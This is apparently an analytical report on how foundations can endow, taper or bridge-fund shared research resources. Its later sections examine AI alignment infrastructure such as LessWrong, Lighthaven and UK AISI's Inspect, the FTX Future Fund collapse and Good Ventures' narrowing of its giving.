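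Critics also worry that an endowment can keep a resource going after its users have left. Ithaka S+R note that an endowment partly separates a service from its market. One librarian asked Zalta what would keep the encyclopedia good if libraries couldn't cancel a subscription. He pointed to its editors, its advisory board and the Stanford dean to whom it reports. Its unpaid authors are perhaps a better safeguard, because philosophers would stop writing for an encyclopedia that their colleagues no longer read, but a database produced entirely by paid staff doesn't have this safeguard.

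The risk of obsolescence can go into the formula. Suppose that each year there is a 5% chance that users stop needing the $5 million resource, and call this chance p. With steady costs, the expected cost of running it for as long as users need it is C / (r + p), or $5 million divided by 0.09, which is $56 million in today's money. The permanent fund still has to hold $125 million, because nobody knows when the need will end. On average, then, $69 million of its present value would go to something nobody needs, unless the terms release it. The 5% is only an illustration, but it is close to the rate at which the older databases in Imker's sample disappeared. (Many of those closed for lack of money, so the true rate of obsolescence is probably lower.)

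A release clause specifies in advance when the capital becomes free and who gets it. The encyclopedia's refund terms are one example, and they work well partly because nearly 600 institutions share the money, so no single library would gain much by pushing for closure. A foundation that stood to recover $125 million would have a strong reason to judge the resource outdated, and the resource's staff would have an equally strong reason to disagree. It seems better to send released capital to another resource in the same field and to have outside reviewers with no stake in either one judge, perhaps every ten years, whether users still need the first.

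The hardest objection to answer is that costs can outgrow an endowment. At a 4% real return, covering arXiv's fiscal 2023 costs would have required an endowment of about $84 million, which would have covered only half the budget two years later. The encyclopedia's editors planned to apply for new grants whenever they wanted to expand beyond what the endowment could support. That works for a one-time project such as a software upgrade, but not for extra staff who will be needed every year afterwards.

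Foundations can avoid some of this by endowing only the part of a resource that has to continue. At a 4% real return, an endowment for the vacant OBIS post's starting salary of about $107,430 would need roughly $2.7 million, or $5.4 million if pay grew by 2% a year above inflation. Benefits and overheads would add to this, but the total would still be much less than the cost of endowing the whole secretariat, and project funding could continue to pay for temporary work.

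## Notice, tapering grants and bridge funding

Few foundations will set aside enough capital to endow a resource permanently. Most will eventually stop paying, and the resource's future then depends heavily on how they have prepared for that. The preparation is much the same whether a consortium, an agency or a university takes over. Any successor needs time to find money, and the staff need a reason to stay in the meantime.

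### Putting an exit on a calendar

Notice is the time between the funder's announcement and its last payment. The MacArthur Foundation's guidance on ending support allows about a year when a time-limited effort reaches its natural end. The foundation may spread other exits over two to three years, and it sometimes adds a final "legacy" phase that pays for evaluation and infrastructure. A year is short for a shared resource. OBIS took 14 months to get from the commission's first offer to a vote, and Georgia Tech's departments took more than a year to approve two courses.

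A taper is a grant that shrinks on a schedule announced in advance. Suppose a resource costs $5 million a year and a foundation pays 100%, 75%, 50% and 25% of that over four years. The foundation spends $12.5 million in total, enough for two and a half years of full funding. The resource's managers have to raise $1.25 million from other sources in the second year, $2.5 million in the third and $3.75 million in the fourth.

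A tapering grant suits a project moving to membership fees, which come in gradually, and it shows early whether anyone will pay. It suits a handoff to a public agency less well, because an agency's budget line tends to start all at once. The project could lay off people in the second year whom the agency would have wanted to hire in the fourth. OBIS lost its support staff this way when Sloan halved its payment. Full funding up to a fixed date is probably better when the successor is an agency.

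Under a matching condition, a foundation pays only when someone else does, as the Simons Foundation did when it matched arXiv's membership fees. This lets the foundation test a successor's interest before exiting, while there is still time to look for another.

Foundations often make a larger or more flexible final grant. In *Foundation Exits* (Behrens and Gordillo, 2019), a survey of American foundations and non-profits, half of the foundations reported typical final grants of $250,000 to $500,000. That would run a resource that costs $5 million a year for five weeks at most. A final grant of this size does more good if it pays for a one-time job that lowers later costs, such as documenting the code or building a system to collect fees. Non-profits in the survey found general operating support especially hard to replace, so increasing it in the last year may only make the drop in funding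 steeper.

The successor also needs the data, code, name and staff, which can move at different times. A project can deposit a full copy of its data elsewhere and publish its code under an open licence years before the exit, at little cost. The name and web address take longer if the grant agreement didn't settle who owns them, because the host's lawyers may have to sign them over. If the resource holds personal data, the successor may also need new agreements with the users.

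The deadline for confirming new funding depends on when staff contracts end. A curator whose contract ends in December will probably start applying for other jobs in the summer, so a successor who confirms funding in November may take over a database without the person who understood it. The foundation can prevent some of these departures by guaranteeing salaries for several months past the planned handoff. It also has to find out who will pay for unused leave, pensions and any severance, since a new employer won't necessarily accept those obligations.

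### What foundations and grantees remember

There is plenty of advice on exits but not much evidence. GrantCraft's *Foundations Moving On* (2013) describes practitioners working by trial and error. Kibbe (2017), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, called the literature "painfully thin" and drew on interviews with grantmakers and grantees. Kibbe singled out one earlier study as rigorous, *Exiting Responsibly* (2011), which the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation paid for. That report covered funders leaving whole fields, not just single grantees, and argued that planning the end carefully can help a funder get the most from its past grants.

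That is plausible, but it is a judgement about good practice. Behrens and Gordillo reviewed the same literature, including the Robert Wood Johnson report, and found an emerging view of what a respectful exit looks like but little research on whether any of the tactics work.

Their own survey went to 407 members of Independent Sector, an American association of foundations and non-profits, in 2018. Only 17 foundations and 26 non-profits completed it, and six of these organisations also gave interviews. The two groups described very different exits:

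| | Foundations | Non-profits |
|---|---|---|
| Most common length of notice | Two to three years | One year or less |
| Grant agreement gave notice of the exit | 53% | 6% |
| Foundation helped build the grantee's capacity | 64% | 6% |
| Grantees helped to plan the exit | Nearly 90% of foundations with a plan | 0% |
| Grantees depended on the foundation | 71% | 33% |

The percentages look more precise than they are, since 6% of the non-profits was a single organisation. Behrens and Gordillo also couldn't match grantees with the foundations that had left them, so the two columns may describe different exits. Foundations that plan carefully and non-profits with a grievance were perhaps more willing to answer.

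On average, four years passed between a foundation's decision to leave and its last grant. A programme officer who has known for years may easily overestimate how long the grantee has known, which probably explains why foundations and grantees differ over how much notice was given. One non-profit that had received steady funding for eight or nine years got less than three months' warning. It had to cut programmes and start emergency fundraising, and its representative thought the disruption had probably cost more than the grant was worth.

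Nearly 80% of the non-profits said the exit had harmed their work. All of the foundations said their exit plan had prepared them to leave, and many cited the plan's existence as their only evidence that the exit had succeeded.

*Exiting From Large-Scale Initiatives* (Cao Yu, Jhawar and Berman, 2017) covers better-known funders but has the same weakness. It draws on interviews with 30 executives and directors from 17 foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Packard. Only a handful of them had been through a complete exit from the kind of local programme being studied, and none of the interviews were with grantees.

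The newest guidance is meant to correct this. In *When Shift Happens*, Bell, Teleki and Vazquez (2025) set out seven elements of a responsible exit, based on the literature, focus groups, interviews with foundation staff and non-profit leaders, and their own experience at three philanthropies. A shorter version, *When Shift Happens, What Does It Mean for Philanthropy to Leave Well?* (Bell, Teleki and Vazquez, 2026), recommends planning the exit before entering a field and tapering grants over at least a year. It says the timing of notice remains a problem, because announcing early can cause needless worry and announcing late leaves grantees no time to plan.

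Laila Bell described one such exit to Grantmakers In Health. The Skillman Foundation in Detroit tapered its grants over three years and gave more to the organisations that stood to lose most, often small ones. It added separate money for fundraising and planning, since non-profits tend to spend flexible grants on the people they serve. Skillman has commissioned an outside evaluation of how its grantees experienced the exit. Jaime Vazquez said in the same interview that the field rarely measures the middle- and long-term effects of exits.

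The advice to give early notice and taper grants slowly is probably sound, but nobody has shown how much it improves a project's chance of survival. The follow-up of NSF's 70 Industry–University centres comes closer to the evidence a foundation needs, because it counted how many were still operating.

### When nobody believes the deadline

Even long notice fails if people don't believe it. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied a similar problem in socialist economies, where state-owned companies that lost money never had to close. He called this a soft budget constraint. Gérard Roland recounts in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) that companies that could count on survival hardly responded to prices and kept demanding more supplies, which led to general shortages. Economists also use the idea to analyse market economies. Kornai, Maskin and Roland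 set out to clarify it in *Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (2003) and compared it with work on other commitment problems.

A foundation that sets a deadline for ending its support can have good reason to extend it when the day arrives. Suppose a database costs $1 million a year to run and is worth $4 million a year to its users. If no successor has come forward by the deadline, paying for another year is better than letting the database close, whatever the foundation said three years earlier. The staff and possible successors can see this in advance, so the staff put off raising money and the successors wait.

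How much belief in a rescue does it take to make a successor wait? Suppose a university would get $1.5 million a year in value from the database and could keep it open by paying the full $1 million. If it pays, it gains $500,000. If it waits, it gets the whole $1.5 million free with probability *q*, the chance that the foundation gives in, and otherwise gets nothing. With value *v* and cost *c*, it should pay only if

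*v* − *c* ≥ *q* × *v*, or *q* ≤ 1 − *c*/*v*

The university therefore waits as soon as it thinks a rescue is more than 33% likely. A national agency that cared about all $4 million of value would pay unless it put the chance above 75%. The successors that gain least from the resource are the easiest to put off, and for many resources they may be the only candidates. (A successor may also hope that another one will pay, which has the same effect.)

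Foundations can create these expectations without meaning to. The Hewlett Foundation made an exploratory grant on nuclear security in 2007 and then extended the work into a seven-year, $24.7 million initiative. Gienapp and colleagues, two of whom worked at Hewlett, describe it in The Foundation Review's *Exit Strategies* (2017). Repeated extensions left staff, grantees and other funders unsure when the initiative would end. When Hewlett left in 2015, people inside and outside the foundation were disappointed. Grantees had had little reason to hurry their fundraising, though the account doesn't show that they delayed it because they expected another extension.

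Cao Yu and colleagues report advice from the Mott Foundation that a funder may say yes, no or "we don't know", but never "maybe". They also heard from the Annie E. Casey Foundation that funders often expand their efforts in the last few years of a programme, which grantees can easily mistake for a sign that funding will continue.

The obvious remedy is a deadline that the foundation can't extend, but this can shut down a sound resource. Suppose an agency has agreed to take over the $1 million-a-year database, but its budget starts six months after the foundation's last payment. If the foundation keeps to the deadline, it saves $500,000, but users lose $2 million of value and the agency inherits an archive whose staff have left.

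A foundation can avoid some of this by deciding in advance what would justify more money. The original grant agreement could offer bridge funding only if a named successor has made a written commitment with a start date, and an outside panel could decide whether that condition has been met. The foundation would then fund a delay by a committed successor, but not the time a possible successor spends deciding. To be worth much, the commitment would have to cover money and hiring, which the governments' adoption of OBIS did not.

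### Carnegie's 10% condition

Matching conditions partly solve the credibility problem because the successor has to commit before the foundation pays. Andrew Carnegie's library grants are the best-known large test. *Andrew Carnegie Built 1,700 Public Libraries* (Price, 2018), citing the *Washington Post*, reports that a town had to provide the land and promise to support the library in perpetuity with 10% of the grant each year. A town that received $25,000 for a building therefore owed its library $2,500 a year and would match Carnegie's spending within ten years.

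Carnegie's secretary, James Bertram, ran the programme. LHRT News' *Libraries and Librarians* (2026), a library history newsletter article, puts the total at about $41 million and says Carnegie funded virtually every community that met the formal terms. Those terms were therefore the main test of whether a town could look after a library.

Carnegie's requirement that towns pay for upkeep probably screened out some that couldn't afford it. According to the website Carnegie Libraries in Iowa, which relies on the historian George Bobinski, 225 American communities turned down an offer. But some refused because they didn't want a steel baron's money, so the number doesn't show how many found the upkeep too expensive.

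Other towns accepted and then didn't pay. LHRT News' *The Women of Rutherford College North Carolina* (2026) describes one that lost most of its commerce when the local college moved out. The town's librarian kept the library going for six years, until she lost her eyesight. In 1926 she wrote that the library rarely opened, and asked whether the books could go to the schools and the building become a community centre. Bertram replied that the town "never kept its pledge" and apparently should not have asked for a library.

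This one case isn't enough to estimate a default rate, and the 225 refusals don't help, because those towns never made the promise. To measure defaults, a researcher would have to compare each town's library spending with its pledge, year by year, and decide whether paying 8% or skipping one bad year counted as a default. The Carnegie archives hold some 50,000 letters and documents about libraries, but the letters alone would be a biased source, since towns that paid without trouble had less reason to write. It would be a mistake to cite the Carnegie libraries as proof that upkeep conditions either work or fail.

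The Rutherford College case shows the weakness of the condition. The town got its building in exchange for a promise, and once the building stood, Bertram had little leverage to enforce it. The Kavli endowments for brain research avoided this problem by requiring each university to contribute $10 million of its own at the start. Carnegie also required a firmer commitment from colleges than from towns, asking them to raise an endowment equal to the building grant. At a 4% return, that endowment would have provided 4% of the building's cost each year, less than the 10% towns pledged, but the capital was there from the beginning.

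Another flaw in Carnegie's formula was that it fixed the upkeep as a share of the original gift, so the required amount did not rise with prices. American consumer prices roughly doubled between 1914 and 1920, so a town could meet its pledge in full and still give its library about half as much in real terms. A modern condition should refer to the operating cost, with an adjustment for wages.

### How much bridge funding is enough

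Bridge funding covers operating costs between the first funder's exit and the successor's first payment. The amount needed depends on how long the successor takes to start paying, which nobody knows in advance, so the foundation has to choose how much risk to accept that the money will run out first.

The simplest assumption is that the successor is equally likely to arrive at any time. In other words, the chance that it arrives next month stays the same however long the project has already waited. If the average wait is three years, the chance that the successor has arrived by year *t* is

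1 − e^(−*t*/3)

For 90% cover, this must equal 0.9, so *t* = 3 × ln 10, or 6.9 years. At $5 million a year, that costs about $35 million.

| Chance that the money lasts until the successor arrives | Length of bridge | Cost at $5 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.1 years | $10 million |
| 63% | 3.0 years | $15 million |
| 90% | 6.9 years | $35 million |
| 95% | 9.0 years | $45 million |
| 99% | 13.8 years | $69 million |

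In 37% of cases, a foundation that budgets for the average wait of three years runs out of money before the successor arrives. The larger bridge would cover 6.9 years and cost up to $35 million, but the successor usually arrives before the money is gone. On average the project would use 2.7 years of funding, or $13.5 million, leaving about $21 million. The foundation could make the $35 million a binding pledge, pay it out quarterly, and use whatever is left elsewhere once the successor takes over.

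However, real successors don't arrive at random, because an agency can rarely pay before its next budget. If no successor could arrive in the first two years and the average wait after that was one year, the overall average would still be three years, but a 90% chance of covering the gap would take only 4.3 years of funding, or about $22 million. Knowing a successor's budget calendar could therefore save a foundation more than $10 million. A successor can also take over in stages, as happened with OBIS, where the mandate, the coordinator and the data manager came years apart.

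The bridge may also lengthen the wait it is meant to cover. This is the soft budget constraint again, because a successor that knows there is money for seven years has less reason to pay in the second. If the average wait rose from three years to four, 90% cover would take 9.2 years and $46 million. The foundation could counter this by letting the resource keep part of the unspent money if the successor comes early, so that the successor has something to lose by waiting. But the foundation would get less back, and it might attract a successor that mainly wanted the money.

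The most serious omission is the chance that no successor ever comes. Call the chance that one eventually does *s*. The formula becomes

*s* × (1 − e^(−*t*/3))

If *s* is 95%, the bridge must grow to 8.8 years, or $44 million, to have a 90% chance of working. If *s* is 90% or less, no bridge is long enough to reach that 90% chance. If *s* is 80%, which may be optimistic for a resource without an obvious public body to take it over, the $35 million bridge has only a 72% chance of working.

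The longer a foundation waits without a successor appearing, the less likely one is to come. Starting from that 80%, the chance that no successor will come rises from 20% at first to 40% after three years without one, and to 71% by the end of the 6.9-year bridge. A foundation could therefore plan a review after three years and continue only if a candidate had taken a definite step, such as requesting a budget line. Otherwise the remaining money would probably do more good paying for an orderly closure. Archiving the data and documenting the code take skilled people several months, so the foundation should keep money for this work separate from the bridge and start spending it before those people leave.

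## What alignment infrastructure consists of and what happened when funders left

A foundation can taper its grants or arrange bridge funding only if it plans its exit. Two donors have stopped funding all or part of AI alignment since 2022, and neither published a timetable first. One went bankrupt and the other narrowed its giving.

### Seven kinds of resource

Grantmakers usually use the term AI safety, which covers alignment research, policy work and efforts to prevent misuse. There are about seven kinds of shared resources for alignment research. The figures below for LessWrong, Lighthaven and MATS come from a December 2025 appeal to donors by Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in Berkeley. Those for Neuronpedia and Apollo come from Manifund, a platform that gives individual experts budgets for making grants.

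| Resource | Example | Known cost or funding | Main payer | Legal home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation software | Inspect, a toolkit for testing AI models | – | UK government | UK AI Security Institute |
| Access to model internals | Neuronpedia, tools for examining what happens inside a model | First grant of $2,500 in 2023 | Several donors | – |
| Computing power | The Center for AI Safety's cluster | – | Donors | US non-profit |
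| Forum | LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum | Over $1 million a year | Mostly individual donors | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| Training programme | MATS, which pairs new researchers with mentors | About $1.2 million for its venue in 2025 | Donors | US non-profit |
| Shared offices and event space | Lighthaven, a campus in Berkeley | $3.6 million in 2025 | Organisations that rent it | Lighthaven LLC, part of Lightcone |
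| Independent evaluator | Apollo Research, with about 40 staff | Some $2.3 million in early grants | Donors at first, later investors | Public benefit corporation |

Donors paid to start everything in the table except Inspect. Lighthaven now comes closest to covering its own costs. It earned $3.2 million from events and programmes in 2025, or 89% of its costs, but more than a third of that revenue came from MATS, which is moving to its own space. Lightcone still expects Lighthaven's revenue to grow by $100,000–200,000 in 2026. Almost all of Lighthaven's other clients pay more per day than MATS did, though fully replacing MATS with them will probably take more than a year.

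A forum has much less to sell. Researchers use LessWrong to post and criticise alignment work, often years before any journal would print it. Lightcone estimated that advertising on the site's 20 million yearly page views would bring in about $40,000, or at most 4% of what the site costs. AI is also raising those costs. New posts and comments more than tripled in 2025, and many of them were machine-written. Lightcone built a tool that cut moderation time by about 40%, but if that saving applies to each item, total moderation time still nearly doubled.

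Some resources are cheap to build. In January 2024, a $190,000 grant through Manifund paid consultants to write WMDP, a set of about 3,600 questions on knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers. Researchers now use it as a standard test of methods for removing such knowledge from a model. The grant covered only construction, so a new edition would need another funder.

### One couple's money

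Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. A public digest of funders from August 2026 has these estimates of AI safety giving, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
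| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | 35 | 30 |
| Six smaller funders | 29 | 63 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 56% |

(Two of the smaller funders have only one estimate each, which the table uses for both years.)

The numbers are the author's best guesses, and some money appears in two rows, for example when Coefficient funds another grantmaker. The overlap is small. Lightcone's new funding platform accounts for $20 million of the 2026 total, much of it from donors who have their own rows, but removing the platform changes Coefficient's share by less than one percentage point.

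Other weaknesses matter more. The $400 million for 2025 includes only grants that Coefficient has published, so Coefficient's true share was probably above 72%. Longview mostly advises other donors, and its 2026 figure doubles the amount it added in the first half of the year. The figure for the OpenAI Foundation is a guess at how much of a $1 billion budget for all causes will go to AI safety. Without the OpenAI Foundation, and with half as much from Longview, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 73%, about the same as the year before. The apparent fall in concentration therefore depends on money that Longview and the OpenAI Foundation may not spend.

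Coefficient Giving wrote in a 2026 recruitment post that it expected to move about $1 billion from Good Ventures into AI work that year, which supports the largest number in the table. It also advises dozens of other funders, so its judgement affects more money than the table shows. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives, plans to distribute $20–40 million. But its *SFF 2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* reserves $6–12 million of this for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so not all of it is for AI work.

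The founders of Good Ventures also want to spend down their fortune, and the foundation's giving is approaching the level this requires (Berger, 2025, *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*). Every resource that depends on Good Ventures will eventually need another funder, even if the foundation's views on AI never change.

### The FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund lasted nine months and ended without notice to its grantees. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, run by Sam Bankman-Fried, launched it in February 2022. On 11 November 2022 FTX filed for bankruptcy and the fund's whole team resigned, according to a Reuters report summarised by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

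FTX and its executives had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, according to New York Times figures cited in *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*. An investment in the AI company Anthropic made up $500 million of this. The rest averaged less than $500,000 per organisation, which could still be most of a small group's annual budget.

People who had only been promised money generally did not receive it. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* cites a Cambridge doctoral student who told Reuters he had to drop out.

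Grantees who had already been paid faced a different problem, because a bankrupt company's estate can demand some past payments back for its creditors (a clawback). The Deep Dive mentions the rule for payments made within 90 days of the bankruptcy filing. American law also lets an estate pursue fraudulent transfers from the previous two years, a period that covered the fund's entire existence. In February 2023, FTX asked recipients of its payments to return them by the end of the month.

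BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, returned all its FTX money under a settlement. Effective Ventures, a charity that had passed some FTX money on to others, also settled. A commenter in habryka's *Quick takes*, a forum thread, pointed out that the court papers described suing many of the smaller recipients as uneconomical. The deadline for new claims passed in November 2024 (Molly, 2024, *The FTX Bankruptcy Statute of Limitations Has Expired*). Some grantees had therefore spent two years, more than twice the fund's lifetime, unsure whether they owed money.

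Lightcone had received about $4 million from FTX and had spent almost all of it by the time of the collapse. It settled with the estate using $1.7 million that Tallinn and a company associated with SFF advanced against future gifts. Tallinn pays only half of what SFF's advisers recommend for Lightcone until the deductions reach $1.29 million. SFF therefore matched donations to Lightcone's December 2025 appeal, three years after the collapse, at 12.5% instead of 25%. On the maximum of $2.6 million in donations, that meant $325,000 instead of $650,000.

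Open Philanthropy offered some bridge funding and invited requests from projects stranded by the collapse (*Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by...*), but it had less money itself at the time. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (2024) reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then recovered to about three-quarters of their earlier value. It also described a "sizable funding gap" in AI risk and pandemic prevention. Both donors' fortunes came from technology, so it isn't very surprising that the main source of bridge funding was short of money when the other donor failed.

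### Good Ventures narrows its giving

Good Ventures announced in June 2024 that it was leaving "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the affected grantees, and said that the decision didn't reflect the value of their work. It had expanded so quickly that its leaders no longer had time to engage with each area. It stressed that it, not Open Philanthropy's staff, had made the decision.

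*Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift*, a forum thread from later that year, points out that neither organisation published a list of what it was dropping. Potential successors therefore had to work out from rumours and comments which projects needed funding. The replacement was uneven. According to a reply in the thread, another fund had agreed to support the research group Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, while its work on whether digital minds can have feelings had raised some money but no long-term commitments.

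In the comments on Open Philanthropy's *An update from Good Ventures*, Moskovitz wrote that energy, attention, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". He felt responsible for what grantees did, had disagreed with the results too often, and no longer wanted to be responsible for the rationality community, the network around LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that the policy functioned as a blacklist of people and methods, since Lightcone plainly worked on AI safety, which Good Ventures still funded.

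They also disagreed about how the exit would affect other donors. Moskovitz thought the movement had become less attractive to them, partly because it defended too many fringe opinions. Habryka thought the movement's willingness to follow strange arguments had attracted donors such as Tallinn. Giving by other funders has grown since, but much of the new money comes through organisations with no close tie to LessWrong, so the growth doesn't show who was right.

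A forum is more likely than a marine database to lose funding because its users embarrass the funder, who may have to answer for what strangers write there. Money was never the main obstacle for Good Ventures, so it probably would have stopped supporting LessWrong even if the site had cost less to run.

Good Ventures later reversed part of the decision. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy reported that it would again consider work on digital minds and a wider range of AI policy. Two months later, Lightcone said Coefficient still couldn't fund it.

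### Lightcone's search for new payers

Lightcone Infrastructure began as a project of the Center for Applied Rationality, another non-profit, and later became a separate charity, according to an earlier Lightcone grant application. After the separation, it controlled its own budget but had no parent organization to cover a deficit.

In late 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure asked the public for about $3 million to cover the next twelve months, citing a "shifting funding landscape" in its appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*. The target included two interest payments of $1 million each on Lighthaven's mortgage, one of them deferred during the disruption after FTX's collapse. The appeal raised just over $2 million. Grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund in mid-2025 covered the deferred payment, so Lightcone didn't need an expensive loan.

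In 2025, Lightcone Infrastructure spent $3.1 million more than it earned. Of that shortfall, $400,000 came from Lighthaven, about $1.7 million from LessWrong and other projects, and $1 million from deferred interest. Donations almost exactly matched the shortfall, which left Lightcone with less than a month of funding in December.

In its next appeal, Lightcone said that with less than $1.4 million it expected to close, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere to keep LessWrong's content. With $1.4 million, it could survive by mortgaging a neighbouring property. It needed $2 million to carry on as before and hoped for $3 million. By June 2026 the counter on Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* stood at $1,457,155, which was $57,155 above the closure threshold. The counter may leave out gifts made by other routes, so Lightcone could have been further from closing.

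Lightcone's central position made some money harder to get. SFF bars advisers from recommending grants to their friends, so about half of them have typically had to stand aside from decisions about Lightcone. Some newer programmes, including one run by the British research agency ARIA, fund research projects but not shared infrastructure.

In July 2026 Lightcone launched Lightcone Commons, a platform where donors choose expert evaluators and split the cost of grants they agree on. Lightcone expected to distribute $15–25 million in the first round, with recommendations due by 23 October. Tallinn offered $10 million if other donors supplied the same amount. Moskovitz planned to contribute about $5 million, so he is working with Lightcone again, now as a customer, two years after Good Ventures' exit.

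The platform charges a 3% fee. Four $20 million rounds a year would earn $2.4 million, more than the $2 million Lightcone sought from donors for 2026. The surplus would be smaller because large funders get a discount and the platform has its own costs. Still, this is the first plan that could pay for LessWrong's upkeep without appeals to donors. The fees would depend on the total amount donors give, however, so a bad year for donors would reduce both the fees and the donations.

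### Is it too early to plan exits?

Coefficient's recruitment post offers the best case for not worrying about exits yet. In it, Coefficient says that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety over several years, but that there are too few people to choose the grants. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when Coefficient fails to hire one, it says, that money usually sits in an account for another year. Coefficient has reason to stress the shortage in a job advertisement, but it also had to extend the deadline because too few people applied.

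If that is right, a young project may do better to grow than to prepare for a funder's exit. The research group Timaeus started with $143,000 through Manifund in 2023 and later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. That grant was larger than the estimated 2025 total for all the other funders in the digest.

One commenter asked why five well-known organisations, including Apollo and MATS, could each still use another $10 million if money was so plentiful. Coefficient replied that some groups want a wider mix of funders and that "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". Others were waiting because nobody had time to examine their renewal. A shortage of grantmakers can therefore cause the same gap as a funder's exit, because a shared resource must keep paying its staff during the months it waits for approval, even if the money exists.

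Lightcone is a stronger counterexample. It came within weeks of running out of money in a year when Coefficient gave at least $400 million to AI safety. The large total didn't help Lightcone, because the largest funder wouldn't support it and few others could. Open Philanthropy itself had called such heavy reliance on one funder a "structural risk" in 2024.

The danger to the whole field seems to be shrinking. If Coefficient had halved its AI safety giving in 2025, the other funders would have had to give 130% more to fill the gap. On the 2026 estimates, they would need to give 63% more. That is still a lot to raise at short notice, and new donors may prefer starting new projects to maintaining old ones.

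It is too early to plan an exit for every grantee, but not for resources that many others depend on. The preparation is also easiest to fund while money is growing. A donor who can't find enough good projects could give LessWrong a reserve equal to a year's operating costs, which is roughly the amount Coefficient expects one new grantmaker to direct in two weeks.

### What a marine database doesn't face

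Once every new AI model passes a safety test, researchers learn very little from it about which model is safer, whereas a whale sighting recorded in 1995 is still useful. Using the formula for a resource that may become obsolete with a 4% real return, a resource that costs $1 million a year has an expected lifetime cost of $11 million if its yearly chance of obsolescence is 5%, but $1.9 million if the chance is 50%. A donor could reasonably pay the $1.9 million in advance and let the resource close. Lasting funding is more important for the team that writes the next test than for any one test.

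Software ages quickly too. Lightcone spent two months in late 2024 trying out language-model tools for LessWrong and concluded that anything really good would take a lot of work and probably be obsolete within a year. But other items in the table, such as LessWrong's archive and Lighthaven's buildings, should keep much of their value, so a marine database is a closer comparison for them.

Computing costs make long commitments harder because they can rise much faster than salaries. An evaluator may have to run larger models on longer tasks each year, and cheaper chips may not offset this. Suppose its computing bill starts at $1 million a year. At a 4% real return, a ten-year fund needs $8 million if the bill stays the same and $32 million if it rises by 30% a year. If the bill kept rising at that rate, no permanent endowment could cover it.

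Security also limits who can take over. Keeping copies elsewhere can protect a public database, but an evaluator can't distribute confidential test results or unreleased models that way. Coefficient described Anthropic's Mythos Preview as able to find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. An organisation that tests such a model before release needs secure systems and trusted staff, and a university that could host a database might not have either.

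Finally, some of the main users are the companies that researchers are studying. DeepMind and Anthropic use Neuronpedia, and Apollo has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release. These companies could afford the resources they use, but an evaluator that relied on their fees would have a reason to avoid upsetting them. They can also refuse an evaluator access to their next model, and money can't replace that access. OBIS doesn't have this problem, because a fishing company that dislikes what it records can't stop scientists from sampling the sea.

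## Government bodies that could take over alignment infrastructure

An AI company can refuse an independent evaluator, but would find it harder to refuse a government with legal authority. Four public bodies already test AI models or fund research on them: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the EU AI Office and the US National Science Foundation (NSF). As with the ocean commission that adopted OBIS, a successor needs a formal mandate, a recurring budget, permanent posts and the authority to fill them.

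Governments had far more money than the foundations in the earlier takeovers, but in alignment the donor is often richer than the government body. Coefficient Giving expected to move about $1 billion into AI work in 2026, roughly 100 times CAISI's yearly allocation and 12 times AISI's. Only NSF has more to spend, and it has to support nearly every field of science.

### The UK institute

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). No Act of Parliament sets out its remit, so ministers can change it without a vote. Its funding is more settled. DSIT (2025) gave it £66 million for 2025–26 and planned £60 million a year after that until 2029–30, enough to "maintain current operations". If prices rise by 3% a year, the 2029–30 funding will be worth about 19% less than the 2025–26 funding.

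HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) has since announced a further £120 million for AISI, without specifying a period. If spread over the three financial years to 2029–30, this would raise AISI's budget to £100 million a year. AISI had more than 100 technical staff in 2025 and has advertised salaries of up to £145,000, which is high for the British civil service.

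Its best-known piece of infrastructure is Inspect, free software for testing AI models. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for how the model attempts them, and a rule for scoring the results. The procedure can give the model tools, such as a command line, inside an isolated environment where its commands can't harm other machines. Inspect runs the tasks and keeps a log that other researchers can check. Evaluators can also run somebody else's test without rewriting it, which saves a lot of work when many organisations are testing the same model.

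AISI published Inspect in May 2024 under an open licence, so anyone could continue developing it if the institute stopped. They would still need programmers to keep it working with each new model, and British taxpayers currently pay for that work.

AISI also funds outside researchers, mainly through the Alignment Project, which it launched on 30 July 2025 with £15 million. Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) lists partners including Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Canada's AI Safety Institute and two British public funders. On 20 February 2026 the government announced the first 60 grants, to projects in eight countries. By then the fund had grown to £27 million. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million (21%) of that, according to the government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.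 A second round was to follow.

Grants in 2025 ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, and AISI can add computing power and advice from its own researchers. The largest grant would cover LessWrong's running costs for about a year. But these are research grants, so anyone running a resource that needs the same sum every year would have to keep submitting new proposals.

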